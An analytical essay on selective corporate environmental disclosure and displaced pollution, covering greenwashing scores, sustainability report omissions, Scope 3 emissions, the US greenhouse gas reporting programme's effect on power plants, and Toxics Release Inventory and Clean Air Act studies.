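The average score was −0.10, so the typical company published slightly more of its impacts by weight than by count. Among companies with similar sales in the same broad industry, one that did roughly eight times as much environmental damage (one standard deviation more) scored about 0.10 lower, which is nearly half a standard deviation of the score. These effect sizes are from the working version of the study, and the abstract of the published article reports the same pattern.

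Marquis and Toffel had seen arguments for both results, since cleaner companies have less to hide but dirtier ones attract more scrutiny. They conclude from comparing countries that the scrutiny matters more. The number of environmental groups per head in a company's home country had no overall relationship with its score, and neither did civil liberties, but both strengthened the link between damage and lower scores. The extra damage lowered the score by about 0.12 where environmental groups were one standard deviation more common than average, and by 0.09 where they were one standard deviation less common. The difference is statistically significant but not large.

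Companies in more globalised countries also had lower scores, by about 0.10 for each standard deviation on an index of globalisation, and companies listed on a foreign stock exchange scored about 0.03 lower. Marquis, Toffel and Zhou add in *The globalization of corporate environmental disclosure*, a short summary for general readers, that environmentally damaging companies with a foreign listing greenwashed especially little. They attribute this to norms, since managers who must meet stricter financial reporting rules abroad may come to see openness as normal.

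The researchers could not observe motives, and they accept that a company may leave out its worst impacts by accident because its managers have limited attention. They measured conditions only in the headquarters country, although a company may care more about opinion in the countries where it sells. Data on foreign sales were missing for 9,608 of the 15,037 yearly observations. When they handled missing data differently, the result for globalisation was no longer statistically significant, though that method did not account for the grouping of companies within countries.

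A more serious limit for the question of displacement is that the design mainly compares companies with each other and doesn't follow a company through a change in scrutiny. For example, the count of environmental groups is a single figure for each country from 2003. The results could therefore show that damaging companies are less selective in countries with many campaigners, but not that the campaigners made them less selective.

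A heavy polluter can also count as "less selective" while leaving a lot undisclosed. A footnote in the study gives the example of a steel or cement maker that publishes only its greenhouse gas emissions, the main environmental impact in those industries. It gets a low selectivity score because it is "keeping a lot undisclosed, but is disclosing the most damaging indicator". If many damaging companies did this, the main result partly reflects heavy emitters publishing their carbon figures. That would fit the weak version of the claim, in which companies report the measure outsiders watch and leave out other things.

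### Would the score detect displacement?

Suppose that greenhouse gases account for 60 of every 100 dollars of damage a company does, water for 25, waste for 10 and air pollutants for 5. With four impacts, publishing any one of them adds 25 points to the share by count and its own weight to the share by damage. Publishing greenhouse gases lowers the score by 35 points (25 − 60), while publishing waste raises it by 15 and publishing air pollutants raises it by 20. Publishing water leaves the score unchanged, because its weight equals the average.

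| What the company publishes | Share by count | Share by damage | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Water, waste and air pollutants | 75% | 40% | +35 |
| Greenhouse gases only | 25% | 60% | −35 |
| Greenhouse gases and water | 50% | 85% | −35 |
| Greenhouse gases, waste and air pollutants | 75% | 75% | 0 |

The score works well on the third row, which is the kind of greenwashing that Marquis and Toffel set out to measure. But it makes the company that publishes only its greenhouse gases, one of its four impacts, look more candid than the company that publishes all four. In the last row, a company that hides only its water pollution, like the manufacturer with the pipe into the river, gets the same score as a company that hides nothing.

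Suppose a company starts by publishing all four figures. Investors begin to follow carbon closely, and the company drops the other three. Its score falls from 0 to −35, so a researcher who relied on the score would conclude that scrutiny had made the company less selective. If a company that publishes greenhouse gases and water drops the water figure, its score doesn't change. Spillover can also look like an increase in selectivity. If scrutiny of carbon leads a company that published only greenhouse gases to publish everything, its score rises from −35 to 0.

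Marquis and Toffel knew that silent companies and fully open ones both score zero, so they repeated the analysis without the companies that published nothing and got nearly identical results. This check excludes the case in the second row of the table but not the one in the fourth.

The Kyoto Protocol came into force during the study period, which provides something close to an outside change in carbon scrutiny. As control variables, Marquis and Toffel recorded whether a company's home country had ratified the treaty and whether that country had to cut its emissions. Neither had a detectable relationship with the score. Kyoto may have had little effect on company reports, which would not be surprising, since the treaty's obligations fell on governments. But the score would also stay the same if companies had gone from publishing nothing to publishing everything, or if they had dropped only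 a figure of average weight.

A better test would leave out greenhouse gases and calculate the shares for the remaining impacts. In the example, water would then make up 62.5% of the remaining damage, waste 25% and air pollutants 12.5%. If a company went from publishing everything to publishing only greenhouse gases, its share by count and its share by damage would both fall from 100% to 0%. If it dropped only water, its share by damage would fall to 37.5%. Researchers could track each share over time in a difference-in-differences study. Trucost's data should allow this for the impacts they cover.

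Leaving out greenhouse gases would also make the results less sensitive to the price of carbon. If the estimated damage from a ton of greenhouse gas doubled, the score of a company publishing only greenhouse gases would go from −35 to −50, even if its report stayed the same. If the estimate halved, the score would be −18.

No calculation can recover an impact that is missing from the dataset. Suppose the manufacturer also contaminates groundwater with a chemical that no register covers, causing another $40 of damage. If it publishes the four listed impacts, it gets 100% on both shares, although it has disclosed only $100 of the $140 of damage, or 71%. If scrutiny leads companies to leave out whatever outsiders are least able to check, many of their omissions could be of this kind.

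### Checking reports against the news

Researchers can also start from what a company did and check whether its report mentions it. Boiral (2013), in *Sustainability reports as simulacra*, did this for 23 mining and energy companies, including BP, Shell, Rio Tinto and BHP Billiton. He chose reports on 2007 that were graded A or A+ under the Global Reporting Initiative's scheme at the time, so they were supposed to address all its core indicators. Outside auditors had checked most of the reports.

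Five researchers searched news databases, online newspapers, official documents and campaigners' websites for spills, explosions, conflicts with local people and other problems involving these companies in 2007. They kept an event only if at least two independent sources mentioned it and it fell under one of the reporting standard's indicators. They then looked for the resulting 116 events in about 2,700 pages of reports.

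The companies reported 10% of the events clearly and didn't mention 54% at all. They covered the rest in such an incomplete or distorted way that a reader would struggle to recognise the problem. The German energy company RWE, for example, was under investigation by the European Commission for suspected abuse of its dominant position in the gas market. Its report discussed its commitment to fair competition and mentioned the Commission only to say that it wanted independent companies to run the distribution networks. Boiral argues that the omissions were too many, too serious and too closely related to the indicators to be oversights.

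Marquis and Toffel found that heavy polluters, which include mining and energy companies, were less selective. This doesn't contradict Boiral's finding, because Trucost's researchers looked for annual totals while Boiral's looked for particular events, and a company can disclose one and not the other. Petrobras, the Brazilian oil company, disclosed that it had 86 spills in 2007, more than the year before, but the photograph of a spill in its report showed a training exercise. The 23 reports contained well over a thousand photographs, of which only ten clearly showed pollution.

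Outsiders did watch these events, since journalists or campaigners had written about all of them. But few people would have read a story about an Alaskan mine and then checked whether the company's annual report mentioned it. A carbon total appears in the same place every year, and investors can compare it with other companies' totals, so they notice when it is missing. If the attention argument is right, companies can safely leave out a widely reported event when the readers of their reports won't notice its absence.

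Boiral's 90% is best read as covering the most serious publicised problems, because his researchers looked for the most significant events rather than all of them. They read English, Spanish and French, so they may have missed local-language coverage of the Korean, Russian and Indonesian companies in the sample. Some events were accusations, and Boiral counts Shell's silence about discrimination lawsuits as an omission whether or not the claims were justified. He also cites two 2008 rulings against Shell, which may have come after the company finished its report on 2007. Dropping the disputed cases would reduce the share of omissions, but probably not enough to make the reports look balanced.

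His study has an independent source, which Marquis and Toffel's score only partly provides. But the study covers one year and has no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the grading scheme made matters worse by rewarding companies for covering a long list of indicators.

*GHG Reporting and Impression Management* (2018) comes closer to showing a change over time. It examined the climate information in five years of reports from 21 energy companies, again with grades of A or A+, and found that six of the companies had become increasingly opaque. Of 93 reports that an outside auditor had checked, 86 departed significantly from the reporting standard. But the decline in candour was about greenhouse gases, which outsiders are supposed to watch, so it is not evidence that scrutiny of carbon reduced candour about something else. The findings also suggest that even on carbon, an audit is weaker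 protection than it seems.

### Emissions from suppliers and customers

Outsiders watch some greenhouse gas emissions more closely than others. Companies divide their emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 covers emissions from a company's own operations, Scope 2 those from generating the energy it buys, and Scope 3 all others connected with its business, from suppliers' factories to customers' use of its products. For an oil company, Scope 3 includes the emissions from cars and planes that burn its fuel. If it reports only Scopes 1 and 2, "we are missing most of the story", a researcher says in UNSW's *What corporations aren't disclosing about their CO2 emissions* (2023).

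The count-and-weight method would detect this omission if it included Scope 3. Suppose an oil company's emissions are 10 in Scope 1, 5 in Scope 2 and 85 in Scope 3, and it publishes only the first two figures. It has disclosed 67% of the scopes but only 15% of the emissions, which gives a score of +52. But Trucost counted only figures for a company's own operations. The same company could look unusually candid by that measure if it published its own greenhouse gas emissions and omitted everything else.

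Over 4,000 public companies published emissions data in 2020, compared with 150 in 2002, according to UCLA Anderson Review. Reporting on Scope 3 emissions is less common. ISS-Corporate's *Current Trends in Scope 3 Disclosure Rates* (2025) reports that about 29% of 8,231 listed companies disclose them, as do 48% of those worth more than $10 billion.

Companies that report Scope 3 emissions often leave out the most important categories. In University of Otago's *Corporations not disclosing full scope of emissions*, Quyen Nguyen, co-author of a study on the subject in PLOS Climate, says that companies often report categories that are easy to calculate, such as travel, instead of those that matter most, such as the use of the products they sell. She says that data for the bigger categories may be hard to collect, but that the omissions could also disguise a company's true impact. *Material, But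 Missing* (2025), by MSCI, which sells data to investors, similarly concludes that very few companies report the categories that matter most.

Omitting emissions can greatly affect comparisons between companies. Sustainable Investor's *O&G Companies Fail to Report Scope 3 Emissions* describes a study by Clarity AI, another data company, of emissions from businesses that oil and gas companies part-own but don't control. Only 9% of the listed companies reported these emissions, and only one of the 20 largest did. Including them would raise the carbon footprint of an investment portfolio of those 20 companies by 24% and move seven of the companies down a ranking by emissions intensity. Clarity AI has a commercial interest in showing that company reports are incomplete, which is a reason for some caution about its figures.

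These studies document a gap, and the little they show about change over time is evidence against displacement. Griffith University reports, in its account of the same PLOS Climate study, that about 60% of companies that publish Scopes 1 and 2 also publish some Scope 3 emissions, and that they are adding categories over time. This could be spillover or part of a general trend towards openness. Companies that report more categories also don't necessarily disclose much more of their emissions. If an oil company added travel, waste and office supplies to its report, the share of its Scope 3 emissions that it disclosed would hardly change.

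None of these studies compares what companies said about Scope 3 before and after their Scope 1 figures came under new scrutiny, with an unaffected comparison group. A rule that made Scope 1 reporting compulsory for some companies and left Scope 3 voluntary for all would provide a good test. Researchers would need to consider the weight of the categories that companies reported as well as their number, and to estimate the missing emissions without relying on the companies. They would also need to account for companies that don't know their emissions, since ignorance is a more plausible excuse for Scope 3 than for most subjects. An oil company can estimate the emissions from burning its fuel fairly easily because it knows how much it has sold, but a supermarket may not know what its suppliers' suppliers emit.

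Scope 1 emissions may not be a good example of a watched measure that companies report honestly. *Corporate Omissions* (2026), a study of US public companies from 2012 to 2023, finds that companies with higher emissions are systematically less likely to disclose them. Correcting for this raises estimated average Scope 1 emissions by 15–19%. This does not necessarily contradict Marquis and Toffel's finding that the most damaging companies are the least selective, because the two studies measure different things. *Corporate Omissions* examines whether a company publishes its emissions at all, while Marquis and Toffel score the mix of what it publishes. A heavy emitter that publishes nothing scores zero on their measure, the same as a company that discloses everything. The studies also cover different countries and years, and the size of the correction depends on a statistical model of why figures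 are missing, which researchers cannot fully check without those figures.

Scrutiny of Scope 1 emissions could also change where they happen. *Measuring Scope 3 Emissions* (Sapra) presents a theoretical model in which a company can make its product itself, producing Scope 1 emissions, or buy it from a foreign supplier, which makes them Scope 3 emissions. Compulsory disclosure could then lead companies to move production to countries with more lenient rules. A company's Scope 1 figure would fall but still be accurate, so checking it would not reveal the move. Detecting the move would take independent measurements at both sites, which are hard to get from foreign suppliers but much easier to get when emissions move between power plants in the same country.

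## US power plants after greenhouse gas reporting became compulsory

In 2010, a new programme made some US power plants far easier for outsiders to watch, although plants of every size were already sending emissions data to the federal government. Many companies owned both plants that became easier to watch and plants that did not. Researchers can therefore check whether companies that cleaned up the more visible plants let their other plants get dirtier.

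### The reporting programme

Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program, a US facility that emits 25,000 tonnes or more of greenhouse gases a year must report its emissions to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which publishes them. The programme covers about 8,000 facilities, which account for roughly half of US emissions. Congress funded it mainly to inform future climate policy, and it doesn't limit emissions. Facilities certify their own figures, which the EPA checks electronically. The law allows fines of up to $37,500 a day for failing to report or falsifying a report, but as Tomar (2023) noted in *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking*, the EPA had never taken enforcement action under the programme.

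The programme published little new information about power plants. Yang, Muller and Liang (2021), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions*, explain that plants' emissions were already public, but in government spreadsheets that came out roughly every two years and took a lot of work to clean and compare. Under the programme, anyone could find a reporting plant on an interactive map and see its figures for each year, while data on exempt plants remained available only in the spreadsheets. The programme therefore mainly changed how much attention a plant was likely to get, which makes it well suited to studying the effects of scrutiny.

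The exempt plants are very small or hardly ever run. At the average rate in Yang and colleagues' sample, 2,044 pounds of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, a plant reaches the 25,000-tonne threshold after producing about 27,000 megawatt-hours. A 100-megawatt plant could produce that much in 11 days at full power. Some plants below the threshold must still report because they belong to the federal Acid Rain Program. Yang and colleagues therefore matched plants to the EPA's list of reporting facilities instead of applying the threshold themselves.

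### Cleaner reporting plants, dirtier exempt ones

Yang and colleagues studied 2,055 plants that burned coal, oil or gas and operated both before and after 2010, using data from 2004 to 2018. They used difference-in-differences to compare the change at reporting plants with the change at exempt ones. All results in the table are emission rates (carbon dioxide per unit of electricity).

| Plants | Estimated change in emission rate |
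|---|---|
| All reporting plants | −7.1% |
| Reporting plants of listed companies | −9.9% |
| Reporting plants of companies in the S&P 500 | −14.0% |
| Exempt plants whose owners also had reporting plants | +28% to +74% |
| Average across all plants of a company with a reporting plant | No detectable change |

A plant's total emissions can rise even as its emissions rate falls. A plant that cut its rate by 7% and sold 10% more electricity would emit about 2% more carbon dioxide. The National Bureau of Economic Research, which issued the working paper, opens its summary, *Emissions Disclosure Requirements Lower CO₂ Output* (2021), by saying that emissions fell by more than 7%, but the researchers measured the fall in the rate, not in total emissions.

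The fall at reporting plants is fairly robust, ranging from just under 4% to just over 10% in other versions of the analysis. The estimates were smallest when Yang and colleagues calculated emissions from the fuel each plant burned instead of using the plants' own figures. Reporting and exempt plants generally followed similar trends before 2010. Plants in areas that breached federal air quality standards, and so faced other pressure to clean up, responded to the programme much like plants elsewhere.

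Many reporting plants seem to have cut their rates by changing fuel. After 2010, the odds of changing main fuel were about 55% higher for reporting plants than for exempt ones, and the difference came from coal and oil plants. But natural gas became cheap relative to coal in the same years. Yang and colleagues argue that, if the programme had no effect, a coal plant just above the threshold would be no more likely to switch than a similar one just below it. That is a good argument for plants close to the threshold, but their comparison covers plants of all sizes. Cheap gas may well have given a large coal plant a stronger reason to convert than a small generator that runs for a few days a year.

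They attribute the larger falls at listed companies to shareholder pressure, but the evidence for this is mixed. When they tested the difference between listed and other companies directly, it was not statistically significant. The difference between S&P 500 companies and the rest, 11 percentage points, was only just significant. NBER's summary gives that 11% as the fall at S&P 500 companies' plants, but it is the extra fall compared with other plants. Muller (2024), in *Public disclosure affects emission rates at fossil fuel-fired power plants*, gives the fall itself as 14%.

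Any displacement would appear at the exempt plants. Yang and colleagues compared exempt plants whose owners also had reporting plants with plants whose owners had none. Emission rates in the first group rose by 0.25 or 0.56 on a logarithmic scale, depending on the version of the analysis. Yang and colleagues read these figures as rises of 25% and 56%, and NBER's summary repeats those percentages. That shortcut works only for small changes, and the proper conversion gives 28% and 74%.

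The lower figure is more believable because it comes from following each company over time, but it narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance. The higher figure depends on adjusting for differences between companies in size, debt and number of plants, and that model explains almost none of the variation in rates. Both figures rely on a very small comparison group. In 93% of the 744 yearly company observations, the company had at least one reporting plant. That leaves about 50 observations of companies without one, equivalent to about six companies followed throughout.

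### Does the fall survive at the level of the company?

Yang, Muller and Liang later published the study in the *Journal of Accounting, Auditing & Finance*, and its abstract puts more emphasis on the company-level result. They write that the reduction "no longer holds at the firm level" because companies with both kinds of plant moved emissions from one kind to the other.

The data support a weaker conclusion, because the study can't quite rule out that companies cut their average rate by as much as the reporting plants did. Its estimate from following companies over time is a rise of about 7%, with a margin of error from a fall of about 7% to a rise of about 24%.

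Exempt plants are also unlikely to have cancelled the fall in tonnes. A plant with the sample's average output and emission rate emits about 1.2 million tonnes a year, so cutting its rate by 7.1% reduces its emissions by about 87,000 tonnes if its output stays the same. An exempt plant has to start reporting once it emits 25,000 tonnes. A company would therefore need at least four exempt plants, each going from almost no emissions to the threshold, to offset the reduction at one such reporting plant. The average company in the sample owned four reporting plants and only one or two exempt ones.

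The fall could still disappear from a company's average rate if the average counts small plants as heavily as large ones. Yang and colleagues describe the company figure as a weighted average but don't say what the weights are. Suppose a company's plants all start at the same rate, then the rate falls by 7.1% at its four reporting plants and rises by 28% at its exempt plants (1.4 of them, the sample average). The simple average across plants rises by about 2%. The average weighted by electricity falls by close to 7%, because the exempt plants produce so little. Only the weighted average is much use for judging the effect on the climate.

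Another result casts doubt on the size of the rise. The exempt plants that shared an owner with reporting plants were also in the comparison group for the main result, so if they got dirtier, they made the fall at reporting plants look larger than it was. When Yang and colleagues dropped them, the estimated fall shrank from 7.1% to 5.5%. By the study's own counts, these plants probably supplied at least a quarter of the observations of exempt plants. A 28% rise at all of them would alone have produced most of the original 7.1%, so dropping them should have left very little. The rise was therefore either smaller than 28% or limited to some of the plants. The second is possible because the company-level estimates cover only companies with published financial accounts.

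It is also unclear what the companies did at the exempt plants. Yang and colleagues describe companies reallocating production and emissions, but moving production from one plant to another changes the totals at both without necessarily changing the emission rate at either. The rate goes up if a plant burns dirtier fuel or runs less efficiently, perhaps because it starts and stops more often. Companies may have given the exempt plants more of this stop-start work, or they may have spent their maintenance money elsewhere. The second explanation would fit the multitask model, in which effort goes to the plants that outsiders can see. Yang and colleagues found no sign of the simplest evasion, trimming a plant's emissions to just under the 25,000-tonne threshold. The number of plants just below it didn't jump in 2010 or 2012.

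### Factories and their competitors

Tomar studied the same programme mainly at industrial facilities whose emissions had never been public. He found that their total greenhouse gas emissions fell by 7.9% after the EPA published the figures, compared with Canadian facilities, which had been disclosing theirs for years. This is close to Yang and colleagues' 7.1%, but their figure measures a rate rather than total emissions.

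Tomar argues that facilities cut emissions because they learned how they compared with their peers. The spread of emissions within an industry shrank by 20–31%. Facilities that emitted more for their output than their peers made larger cuts, but only once the figures showing this were public. In the 2022 version of Tomar's paper, a facility's rank on 2010 emissions, which the EPA published in January 2012, predicted its cuts in 2012. Its rank on 2011 emissions, which nobody outside the EPA could see until 2013, did not improve the prediction. If dirty facilities had been catching up as their technology aged, the unpublished ranking should have predicted cuts as well. Companies that looked up their competitors' financial filings more often also made larger cuts.

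Both studies find a fall at the facilities that outsiders watch. Tomar also found that facilities had not achieved it simply by cutting output or moving it abroad, and that their owners' capital spending rose. These findings don't rule out displacement within the US, because his emissions data come from the programme and so leave out small facilities below its threshold. He can test whether production left the country, but a move to an exempt US plant would be much harder for him to detect. Yang and colleagues could look for such moves only because power plants have reported to the government for so long. Similar displacement could have happened in manufacturing without leaving much trace in Tomar's results.

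Researchers disagree about why companies responded. Tomar found no strong evidence of pressure from investors, customers or the public. The cuts were larger where a facility's senators had progressive voting records on climate, which suggests that companies feared future laws. Yang and colleagues favour shareholder pressure as the explanation. They doubt that the threat of regulation was the cause, because reporting plants' emission rates did not rebound after the government repealed the Clean Power Plan, a planned limit on power plant emissions, in 2017. This is weak evidence, because a company that has converted a coal plant to gas is unlikely to convert it back when a rule disappears. Power companies and factories may also have responded for different reasons.

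Yang and colleagues count 2010 as the first year after the change, although outsiders could not see the programme's data until 2012. Tomar found no significant change in emissions while facilities were measuring them and reporting them only to the EPA. If publication is what matters, including 2010 would make Yang and colleagues' estimated effects too small, for both reporting and exempt plants.

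### How good a test of displacement this is

Scrutiny should change for reasons outside the companies' control, and the programme meets this condition better than any evidence from company environmental reports. No single power company chose the threshold, and the EPA proposed it only in April 2009, so companies had little time to rearrange their plants in advance. The data also follow the same plants before and after reporting became compulsory. Company-level comparisons are less secure because companies buy and sell plants. If a company sold its cleanest exempt plant, the average emission rate of its remaining exempt plants would rise even if no plant had changed.

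The study's main strength is that the older government data cover exempt plants whether or not their owners want to disclose anything about them. Plants report those figures themselves, but under separate legal obligations, and the check based on fuel consumption gives some protection against false figures.

The comparison group is the weakest part of the evidence. For the main result, the reporting plants include nearly all the big ones, and the exempt plants are tiny. For the displacement result, the comparison depends on about 50 observations of companies without reporting plants. There is good evidence that reporting plants became cleaner, though cheap gas may explain part of this, but only suggestive evidence that the programme made their owners' other plants dirtier.

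If that second result is right, it is displaced conduct. No company had to publish a false figure or leave one out, and an auditor who checked every published figure would find nothing wrong. But someone who looked up a power company on the EPA's map could still be misled, because they would see the plants that were getting cleaner and not the ones that were getting dirtier. The disclosure is selective even though no one at the company decides what to disclose, because the rule determines which plants must report and the company adjusts its conduct in response.

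Power plants also show that companies can react to scrutiny even when they are not hiding data, since the data on exempt plants were public all along. Yang and colleagues take the shift in emissions as evidence that companies expected disclosure to cost them something, because moving emissions is itself expensive. On that reading, companies considered plants with public data that nobody read nearly as safe as plants with secret data, which fits the attention argument.

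The programme may have had a better effect on what companies say. Luu, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Does mandatory greenhouse gas emissions reporting program deter corporate greenwashing?*, followed 2,731 listed US companies from 2007 to 2022 and found that greenwashing fell after the programme began. Companies improved their environmental, social and governance performance and made fewer inflated claims about it. This could be spillover, since these measures cover much more than carbon. But a combined score can't show whether a company became more open about its waste water. A company can also make fewer inflated claims by publishing less, as some do in Lyon and Maxwell's model.

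### The programme's uncertain future

The programme was still in force in late October 2026, but the EPA may soon end most of it. In September 2025 it proposed removing the reporting obligations for 46 categories of emitter, and in February 2026 it moved the deadline for reporting 2025 emissions from March to October (EPA, *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025*, 2026). On 14 October it postponed the deadline again, to 10 March 2027. National Law Review's *States Continue to Expand GHG Reporting as EPA Delays Federal Requirements Again* (2026) reports that the EPA was still considering more than 50,000 comments on the proposed repeal, and that two environmental groups sued over the delay on 22 October.

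The EPA told Utility Dive, a trade news site, that the programme has "no material impact on improving human health and the environment". That is hard to reconcile with Tomar's 7.9%, although the agency could cite the company-level result for power plants to support its claim.

If the EPA repeals the programme, researchers will be able to study another outside change in scrutiny, this time a reduction. The plants that used to report might become dirtier again and the exempt ones cleaner, though fuel conversions would probably stay in place. Researchers could check this for power plants as long as the government keeps publishing the older data, but they could not check it for most factories because the repeal would end the data too.

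Muller advises anyone designing a disclosure rule to cover as many emitters as possible, so that companies have fewer places to move emissions to. Washington State is doing something like this for electric power entities, which will have to report any emissions above zero, starting with those in 2027. The previous threshold was 10,000 tonnes. Companies there could still move emissions to neighbouring states, or from carbon dioxide to a pollutant that the rule doesn't cover.

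## US toxic chemical reports and air monitors: pollution outside the measured channels

A factory can vent waste into the air, pipe the same waste into a river, bury it, or pay another company to take it away. If outsiders track only one of these methods, the factory can switch to another. It doesn't have to move production to a different site, which power companies may have done after greenhouse gas reporting became compulsory. Researchers can look for such switches using two US systems: a public inventory of the toxic chemicals that industrial plants release, and the network of air monitors that regulators use to decide whether a county's air is clean enough.

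### What the Toxics Release Inventory counts

Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory in 1986. Certain facilities must report each year how much of each listed chemical they release into the air, water and soil, and the EPA must publish the figures. GAO's *Toxic Chemical Releases* (2007), a report by Congress's auditors, puts the number of listed chemicals at 581. The inventory sets no limits on releases, so a facility can be fined for a false report but not for a high figure. Most of the figures are engineering estimates, not measurements.

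According to EPA's *Basics of TRI Reporting*, a facility must report if it has the equivalent of at least 10 full-time employees, belongs to a covered industry and handles enough of a listed chemical. For most chemicals, the threshold is 25,000 pounds a year manufactured or processed, or 10,000 pounds used in some other way, for example as a cleaning solvent. Because the threshold applies to the amount handled rather than released, a plant that uses 9,000 pounds of solvent a year and lets it all evaporate doesn't have to report it, while a plant that processes 30,000 pounds and releases none does.

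Releases have probably drawn more attention than the rest of the inventory because the EPA published them first. Facilities had to report releases from the start but, according to EPA records, had to report the amounts they recycled, treated or burned for energy only from 1991. Release figures are also easier to use. People living near a plant want to know what comes out of it, and a newspaper can rank local plants by pounds released, while a figure for waste "treated off-site" needs explaining.

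Seven more industries, including electric utilities and metal mining, first reported for the year 1998. EPA's *1998 Toxics Release Inventory Public Data Release* (2000) made their figures public in May 2000.

### What companies did after investors reacted

Khanna, Quimio and Bojilova (1998), in *Toxics Release Information*, studied how investors responded when the EPA published each year's inventory. From 1990 to 1994, chemical companies' share prices fell by a statistically significant amount in the day after publication. Khanna and colleagues argue that repeated publication made this possible, because investors could compare each company's figures with its earlier ones and with its competitors'.

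The losses led companies to reduce their on-site releases but transfer more waste off-site, and had a negligible effect on the total toxic waste they generated. Off-site transfers were less watched than on-site releases, but Khanna and colleagues could measure them from the same inventory. If the losses caused the shift, this is displaced conduct rather than displaced reporting, since anyone could look up the transfers.

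Whether the shift did any harm depends on where the waste went. A specialist treatment plant may destroy a solvent that the factory would have vented, but the waste may instead go to a landfill near other people's homes. Outsiders could learn little about this from the inventory in the early 1990s, because commercial hazardous waste plants did not report to it until 1998.

The evidence that stock losses caused companies to cut releases is weaker than the evidence that investors reacted. A company's loss depended partly on its pollution record, and companies with very high releases had the most room to cut them. The reporting rules also changed partway through the period. Gibson, whose research on the Clean Air Act appears below, notes that the new requirements caused reported pollution to rise sixfold between 1990 and 1991, so he drops the years before 1992.

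Other research on the inventory shows less sign of displacement. *Can adoption of pollution prevention techniques reduce pollution substitution* (2019) examined what happened when facilities adopted techniques that prevent waste, such as changing a production process, between 1991 and 2011. Releases to air and water fell equally, so the facilities don't seem to have moved pollution from one to the other. Treated and recycled waste rose relative to total releases, but this ratio can rise just because releases fall. If a plant keeps treating 100 pounds of waste while its releases fall from 100 pounds to 50, the ratio doubles. The study also concerns techniques that plants chose to adopt, so it is better evidence on how to avoid displacement than on the effects of scrutiny.

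Bui (2005), in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, studied petroleum refineries and found that existing rules on non-toxic pollutants may also have reduced toxic releases. She concluded that observers had overstated the inventory's effect on those releases and underestimated the benefits of the rules. Equipment that a refinery installs to meet a rule on ordinary air pollution may also capture some toxic chemicals. If so, the watched measure was the ordinary pollutant, and some of the fall in toxic releases after the inventory began would have happened without it.

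### When a plant drops off the list

The thresholds can make releases seem to fall much faster than they do. Suppose ten plants each use slightly more than 10,000 pounds of a solvent a year and release 5,000 pounds of it. The next year, they all cut their use and releases by 5%, which takes three of them below the threshold. If those three stop reporting, reported releases fall by about a third.

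| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual releases | 50,000 lb | 47,500 lb | −5% |
| Plants reporting | 10 | 7 | |
| Reported releases | 50,000 lb | 33,250 lb | −34% |

About 85% of the reported fall is a counting artefact, a change in the published figure caused by the counting rule, not the pollution. Nobody in the example lied or left out anything the law required. The three plants stopped reporting because they use less solvent, and treating their missing reports as zeros credits them with cutting their releases by 100%.

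Bennear (2008), in *What do we really know?*, studied how far reporting thresholds mislead people who use such data. She used records from Massachusetts, where the Toxics Use Reduction Act makes facilities report how much of each chemical they use as well as how much waste they generate. These records show which facilities were already close to the threshold before they stopped reporting. Bennear estimated that thresholds could account for up to 40% of the decline in reported releases in the state. Facilities below the threshold no longer reported their releases, so outsiders watching the reported total could not see them, and Bennear had to infer them.

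Thresholds also let plants deliberately avoid reporting. The inventory applies them to each chemical separately, so a plant that replaces 12,000 pounds of one listed solvent with 6,000 pounds each of two others can stop reporting without using less solvent. This would be displaced reporting if the plant did it to escape publicity. The published data look the same whether a plant split its solvents, used less or closed down.

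Other rule changes have distorted the figures in the opposite direction. According to J. J. Keller's *§372.25 Thresholds for reporting* (2026), a compliance company's copy of the regulation, the threshold for manufacturing or processing was 75,000 pounds in 1987. It soon fell to 25,000, which brought in plants that had been polluting all along. The mercury threshold fell to 10 pounds in 2000. Reports can also lose detail, because facilities that qualify may file a short form instead of the full one. GAO warned in 2007 that EPA changes could reduce the environmental information available to many communities.

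However, thresholds are a poor explanation for the shift that Khanna and colleagues found. A plant that falls below the threshold for a chemical stops reporting both its on-site releases and its off-site transfers, so both figures should fall.

### Cleaner air and dirtier water: two opposite findings

US regulators monitor some air pollutants much more closely than anyone checks the inventory. Under the Clean Air Act, the EPA sets limits for six common pollutants. If one monitor in a county records pollution above a limit, the EPA can declare the whole county in "non-attainment". The state must then write a plan to reduce the pollution, which usually includes tougher emission permits for industrial plants. If the state fails to act, it can lose federal highway money.

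Controls on water pollution leave out many of the chemicals in the inventory. It covered 689 chemicals when Gibson studied it, while the priority list under the Clean Water Act had 126. Some air-cleaning equipment also creates dirty water. Wet scrubbers, for example, wash particles out of exhaust gas.

Greenstone (2003), in *Estimating Regulation-Induced Substitution*, tested whether air rules made iron and steel plants pollute water and land more. He used the inventory to compare releases of lead, particulates and ozone-forming pollutants from plants in non-attainment counties with those from plants elsewhere. Total releases fell, with roughly equal reductions in releases to air and to all other media. He found little evidence that the rules had increased releases into waterways or the ground.

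Gibson (2019), in *Regulation-Induced Pollution Substitution*, used the same inventory and found that regulated plants more than doubled their releases into water. The working version, Gibson (2016), describes the design in detail.

| | Greenstone | Gibson |
|---|---|---|
| Industries | Iron and steel | All in the inventory |
| Years | 1987–1997 | 1992–2014 |
| Plants treated as regulated | All in a non-attainment county | Those within 1.07 km of a monitor that exceeded the limit |
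| Outcome | Yearly changes in releases | Level of releases before and after |
| Releases to air | Fell | −38% |
| Releases to water | No sign of a rise | +105% |

Gibson argues that the definition of a regulated plant explains much of the disagreement. Regulators trying to get a county below the limit have most reason to act near the monitor that exceeded it. He found that plants within about a kilometre of such a monitor cut their air emissions sharply, while plants further away in the same county hardly changed theirs. If 5 plants out of 100 in a county double their water pollution and the rest don't change theirs, the average rise is 5%, which a study that counts all 100 as regulated could easily miss.

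He also argues that studies of yearly changes understate the effect of regulation, because air emissions fell in the first few years and then levelled off. If a plant cuts its emissions by 40% in one year and holds them there for the next nine, its average change is only about 4% a year.

He checked both arguments by changing his own design to resemble the earlier studies. With either or both of their design choices, the estimated fall in air emissions was between about 1% and 8%, instead of 38%. When he counted every plant in a non-attainment county as regulated, the estimates for other media were also small and statistically indistinguishable from zero, much like Greenstone's.

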